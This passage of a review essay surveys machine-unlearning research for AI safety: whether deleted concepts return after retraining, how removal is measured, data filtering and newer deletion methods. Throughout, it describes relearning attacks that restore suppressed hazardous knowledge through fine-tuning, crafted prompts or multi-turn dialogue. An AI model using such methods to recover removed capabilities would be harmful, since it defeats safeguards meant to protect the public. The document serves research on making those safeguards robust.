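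None of these experiments deletes a concept's neurons from a larger model and then retrains it. The closest follow-up, Kapelko's *Cyclic Ablation* (2025), used DistilGPT2 again. Kapelko removed internal features associated with producing false statements, retrained the model on such statements, and repeated the cycle ten times. The behaviour returned every time, while the model's general language ability steadily declined. Sometimes the function shifted to features that Kapelko had already counted as removed. Kapelko didn't compare these results with the effect of removing random features, and the retraining data consisted entirely of examples of the tested behaviour, so the study can't distinguish recovery from fresh learning any better than the original experiment could.

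## Whether deleting concepts can make a model safe

### The argument for deletion

Someone who deletes part of a model to make it safer relies on three premises:

1. The dangerous ability sits in parts of the model that researchers can identify.
2. Deleting those parts removes the ability.
3. The ability stays removed when someone trains the model further.

Lo and colleagues challenge the third premise. They largely assume the first two, although their own pruning was not specific to place names.

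Lo and colleagues propose that developers monitor models for the return of deleted concepts, and suggest that they may need to keep editing a model throughout retraining to stop earlier layers from recapturing those concepts. They tested neither idea. Their saliency score would be a poor way to detect a returning concept, because about half of all neurons score above 0.5 whether or not the concept has returned. Testing the model's behaviour would be more informative. As for repeated editing, Barez, Fu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* that each new round of unlearning starts from a model that earlier rounds have already damaged, so the damage accumulates.

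### Removal, suppression and new learning

When an ability returns after retraining, either the deletion only suppressed it or the retraining data taught it again. The deletion failed only in the first case.

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, give removal an exact definition. Their example is whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949. A method has removed the answer (1948) if the weights would look no different afterwards had the true answer been 1949. In symbols,

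I(U(θ), Y) = 0

Here θ is the trained model's weights, U is the unlearning method, Y is the correct answer, and I is mutual information, which measures how much you can learn about one quantity from another. The weights may still vary by chance, but nobody could use them to work out the year.

Pruning weights does not by itself meet the definition of removal. The formula covers the whole model, so any trace of the answer in the remaining neurons counts against it. The definition also works only for facts that nobody could guess, which excludes most place names and general skills such as coding. Deeb and Roger concede that the definition may be stricter than safety requires, because making knowledge hard enough to reach could be sufficient.

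When a concept or skill is deleted, the edited model should be compared with one that never had the knowledge. If the edited model regains an ability no faster than the other model learns it, the deletion has worked as well as any deletion can, even if both models learn quickly. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense*, a 2026 survey, describes comparison with a model retrained from scratch as the gold standard in older unlearning research. Modern language models are too expensive to retrain, so researchers have looked for substitutes, such as using small models or facts that can't be inferred from one another.

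### Tests that withhold the answers

Deeb and Roger ran their test of held-back facts on the language model Llama 3 8B. They used questions about the years of historical events, general exam questions, and questions from WMDP, a benchmark that uses relatively harmless knowledge as a proxy for hazardous knowledge. Each run retrained the model on 628 questions and tested it on 157 others. For each of the three main unlearning methods they studied, accuracy on the held-back questions returned to at least 88% of the original model's accuracy after the same retraining.

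The 88% recovery rate slightly overstates how much the model recovered, because some correct answers come from guessing. If the original model scored 70% on four-option questions, a model that knew nothing would score about 25% by guessing, giving it a recovery rate of 36%, still far below 88%.

Their fourth dataset, random birthdays for invented people, let them compare the unlearned models with a model that had never learned the birthdays, which reached at most 31.2% after the same retraining. Two of the three unlearning methods had recovery rates below 35%, so they had apparently removed most of the information. The third, RMU, which disrupts a model's internal activity on unwanted text, again had a high recovery rate. Deeb and Roger suspect that facts learned in brief fine-tuning are easier to erase than facts learned in pretraining, and they warn that tests on fine-tuned facts can make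 unlearning look more robust than it is.

They also checked their test on a model that they knew contained hidden knowledge. They trained the birthdays into the first half of its layers, then ran unlearning on only the second half. Accuracy fell to 35%, and retraining on some of the birthdays brought it back to 83% on the rest. This shows that the test can find hidden knowledge, but a low score wouldn't prove removal, since a method might hide each fact in a different place.

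Suriyakumar, Alur and colleagues (2024), in *Unstable Unlearning*, tested seven unlearning methods on Stable Diffusion, which generates images from text. In one task they erased 100 celebrities and then fine-tuned the model on pictures of other celebrities. In another they erased cars, ships and birds and then fine-tuned it on other objects. For four of the methods, the table gives the share of test images in which a classifier recognised the erased subject.

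| Method | Celebrities, before fine-tuning | Celebrities, after | Objects, before fine-tuning | Objects, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 14.4% | 95.0% | 19.2% | 99.0% |
| EraseDiff | 0.0% | 69.3% | 0.2% | 99.5% |
| MACE | 4.2% | 39.1% | 4.5% | 3.3% |
| UCE | 0.1% | 0.4% | 2.3% | 3.0% |

A model can't learn one actor's face from photographs of other people, so the celebrity results are strong evidence of suppression even without a comparison to a model that never learned the face. Recovery also depended heavily on the method. UCE, which calculates its edit with a formula instead of training the model to forget, allowed almost no recovery on these two tasks. It was much less effective against violent and other unsafe content, where the classifier still flagged 65% of images before any fine-tuning.

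In *From Dormant to Deleted* (NeurIPS 2025), Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues used image classifiers small enough to retrain from scratch without the data to be forgotten. In the main experiment, they tried to make a classifier forget 500 unusual pictures of aeroplanes, then fine-tuned it only on the pictures it was meant to remember. With several forgetting methods, accuracy on the forgotten pictures rose from about 50% to nearly 100%. A model that had never seen those pictures stayed at about 50% after the same fine-tuning, so the edited models must have kept some trace of them.

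The researchers chose unusual pictures because a model can recognise a typical aeroplane without having seen that picture of it, so there would be nothing to recover. Many place names are probably closer to the typical aeroplanes, which makes them a poor test of forgetting.

Siddiqui and colleagues found that the vulnerable methods had barely changed the model's weights. To fix this, they moved the weights much further from the original, either by adding random noise to all of them and repairing the model on the retained pictures, or by rewarding distance from the original weights during training. Both versions resisted relearning far better than earlier methods, but the most resistant models were also the least accurate on ordinary test images. Zeroing half of a model's neurons also moves its weights far from the original, so pruning might resist relearning better than smaller edits do if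 the retraining data didn't include the concept.

### Whether the tests put the knowledge back

Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, argue that some of these tests teach the model the knowledge they are meant to detect. They fine-tuned Phi-1.5, a small language model, on between 100 and 500 multiple-choice questions about 200 invented authors. The model is older than the material the questions are based on, so it had no knowledge of these authors to recover. Yet it then did significantly better on questions it hadn't seen. Feng and colleagues conclude that the questions share patterns that help a model guess. A tester who saw the same improvement in an unlearned model could easily mistake it for evidence that unlearning had failed.

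They raise a similar objection to tests that leave the weights unchanged and search for a prompt that brings the knowledge out. By their estimate, a 100-token prompt from one well-known test could carry about 1,500 bits of information, slightly more than the roughly 1,430 needed to specify the answers the model got right. This shows only that the prompt could have contained those answers. The researchers who built the prompt used fewer than ten questions, so it is not obvious how it would have come to contain the answers to the others.

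Feng and colleagues' own experiment is more persuasive. They trained one copy of a model on the test answers, used that copy to construct a prompt, and gave the prompt to the ordinary model, whose accuracy rose from 39.9% to 53.8%. A prompt can therefore pass on information, although here the researchers had deliberately supplied that information.

The answer format also affects the result. With one such prompt, an unlearned model scored 53.9% when choosing a letter and 26.3% when writing the answer out. After fine-tuning, some models also recovered when the researchers scored the letters but not when they scored the text of the answers. Feng and colleagues recommend that testers put as little new information into the model as possible, state how much they allow, and report results for several answer formats.

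This criticism applies most strongly to Lo and colleagues, whose retraining data contained the labels they tested. It applies partly to Deeb and Roger. They chose facts that shouldn't help with one another, but they scored the model on multiple-choice questions and had an ignorant model for comparison only on the birthdays. That model scored 31.2%, a little above chance, which may be a small case of the effect Feng and colleagues describe. The criticism applies much less to the image classifiers, because fine-tuning gave the ignorant model no similar gain.

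Feng and colleagues think current tests can make unlearning look either more or less successful than it is, and they don't claim that it works. They cite an earlier experiment in which a few examples from outside the forgotten material raised a model's accuracy on biology questions from 29.9% to 62.4%, close to its original 64.4%. They treat this as evidence of weak unlearning, although by their own argument the multiple-choice format may account for part of the rise.

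### Who controls later training

A developer that keeps the weights private and controls all further training can act on Lo and colleagues' proposals. It can test the model after every round of training, edit it again if a concept returns, or choose not to train it further. Even a fragile method might then be useful. *Exclusive Unlearning* (2026) describes a method that makes a model forget nearly everything outside a chosen field. After the model was fine-tuned on 400 ordinary instruction examples, attempts to get harmful answers from it succeeded about 40% of the time. The paper concludes that the method suits models that nobody will train further.

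Control over training doesn't solve the whole problem. A company that lets customers fine-tune its private models gives up some of that control, and suppressed knowledge can also come out in conversation. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of LLM Unlearning Robustness under Multi-Turn Interaction* (2026) found that many unlearning methods failed once the model had earlier dialogue to draw on or a prompt to correct itself. It tested only two mid-sized models, again with multiple-choice questions.

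Once a model's weights are public, its developer can't monitor later training or withdraw downloaded copies. Someone who retrains the model may even restore the removed knowledge by accident, since, as *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) notes, fine-tuning for a harmless and unrelated task can undo unlearning. The developer also can't edit the model again while someone else retrains it, so for these models the third premise has to hold without any supervision.

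### Leaving the knowledge out of training

Developers can avoid the problem of deletion by keeping the material out of the training data. Deeb and Roger dismissed this in 2024 as impractical, because it means filtering an enormous body of text and running pretraining again. But in *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues did the filtering with less than 1% of the computing power used for training. They searched the training text for terms linked to biological threats, and in one version had a small classifier review some of the flagged documents. They then trained several models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch and found no loss of unrelated abilities.

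The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of text related to biological threats. According to O'Brien and colleagues, people can consistently undo earlier safeguards within several hundred steps. Fine-tuning on general Wikipedia text did not change the filtered models' knowledge of the subject, but it quickly undid circuit breaking, a method that scrambles a trained model's internal activity on harmful material.

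This is close to the fair comparison, at a much larger scale than the image classifiers. The filtered models had seen little of the material and learned it slowly, even from text on the subject. The models with circuit breaking had seen the material, and their knowledge of it returned after training on text about other things. New learning can't plausibly explain that difference, so the knowledge must have stayed in their weights.

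Filtering also has limits. Developers must filter the data before training, so filtering can't repair an existing model. The filtered models could still use dangerous information placed in the prompt. Adding circuit breaking helped, but no combination of defences withstood an attack that used both fine-tuning and text supplied in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues also suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge but not for tendencies such as toxic language, which a model can learn without particular facts. They acknowledge that 10,000 steps is not many for a determined attacker, though good training data may be harder to obtain than computing time. Making the WMDP datasets and tests reportedly cost over $200,000.

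### Newer methods of deletion

Several papers from 2026 report unlearning that lasts longer. *RepSelect* (2026) proposes that earlier edits were easy to reverse because most methods change the strongest patterns in a model's internal activity on the unwanted text. The model also uses these patterns for ordinary text, so changing them damages its general performance, and later fine-tuning tends to restore them. RepSelect instead changes weaker patterns, which together hold most of what is specific to the unwanted text. The paper concludes that robust forgetting is achievable and depends on where an edit is made as well as how strong it is. If that is right, Lo and colleagues may have pruned the wrong neurons, since their ranking favours those with large differences in activation.

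*Spectral Unlearning* (November 2026) compares models that have unlearned data with a model that never learned it, which most work on language models doesn't do. The researchers made models forget a tenth of a dataset, retrained them on a tenth of the forgotten part, and measured how easily they could extract the rest. They did the same with a model that had learned only the retained data. With their best method, which adjusts each weight matrix as a whole instead of number by number, the results stayed close to that model's throughout. This is the most encouraging result for deletion so far, but the attack was far milder than the one on the filtered models.

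Another approach, described in *Preemptive LLM Unlearning against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing* (2026), is meant to stop a released model from acquiring a forbidden ability even if it never had it. If this worked reliably, the difference between relearning and new learning would matter much less in practice. But making a model hard to train on one subject may also make it harder to train for legitimate purposes. *Not All Change Is Damage* (2026) therefore examines both whether forgetting survives further fine-tuning and whether the model can still learn new tasks.

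### The authors' follow-up

Lo and Barez planned to test other unlearning methods themselves. In a proposal on Manifund (2024), they asked for about $40,000 to remove concepts from language models by several techniques and track the concepts' return in small experiments. They hoped to submit a paper to ICML, a machine learning conference, in 2025. In one passage, they state the aim as demonstrating that unlearning in general "does not work effectively", which presumes the result. Elsewhere they leave the result open, writing that it would also be interesting to find that some methods are more robust.

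Manifund approved a $20,000 grant. The proposal described a series of experiments, but Barez later named *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* as the project's output, which is a review of the field by 19 authors, not including Lo. Meanwhile, Deeb and Roger had tested some of the same kinds of method.

Barez and colleagues cite the pruning paper among works showing that models can relearn unlearned knowledge from a few examples. This considerably overstates the paper's result, since Lo and colleagues retrained their models on nearly 15,000 labelled sentences in every epoch. Barez and colleagues also cite the paper as evidence that models quickly relearn hazardous knowledge, although Lo and colleagues studied the names of places and people.

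The review's main contribution is to question the first premise, which the pruning experiment did not address. Barez and colleagues distinguish knowledge, such as a particular fact, from a capability, which combines many pieces of knowledge and is more widely spread through the model. A model that has forgotten a specific software attack might work it out again from ordinary programming knowledge, without retraining. Deleting that ordinary knowledge would make the model less useful, and perhaps less safe, because it might no longer recognise vulnerabilities in the code it writes. Barez and colleagues consider unlearning most viable for privacy, where the target is a specific set of personal data rather than a capability.
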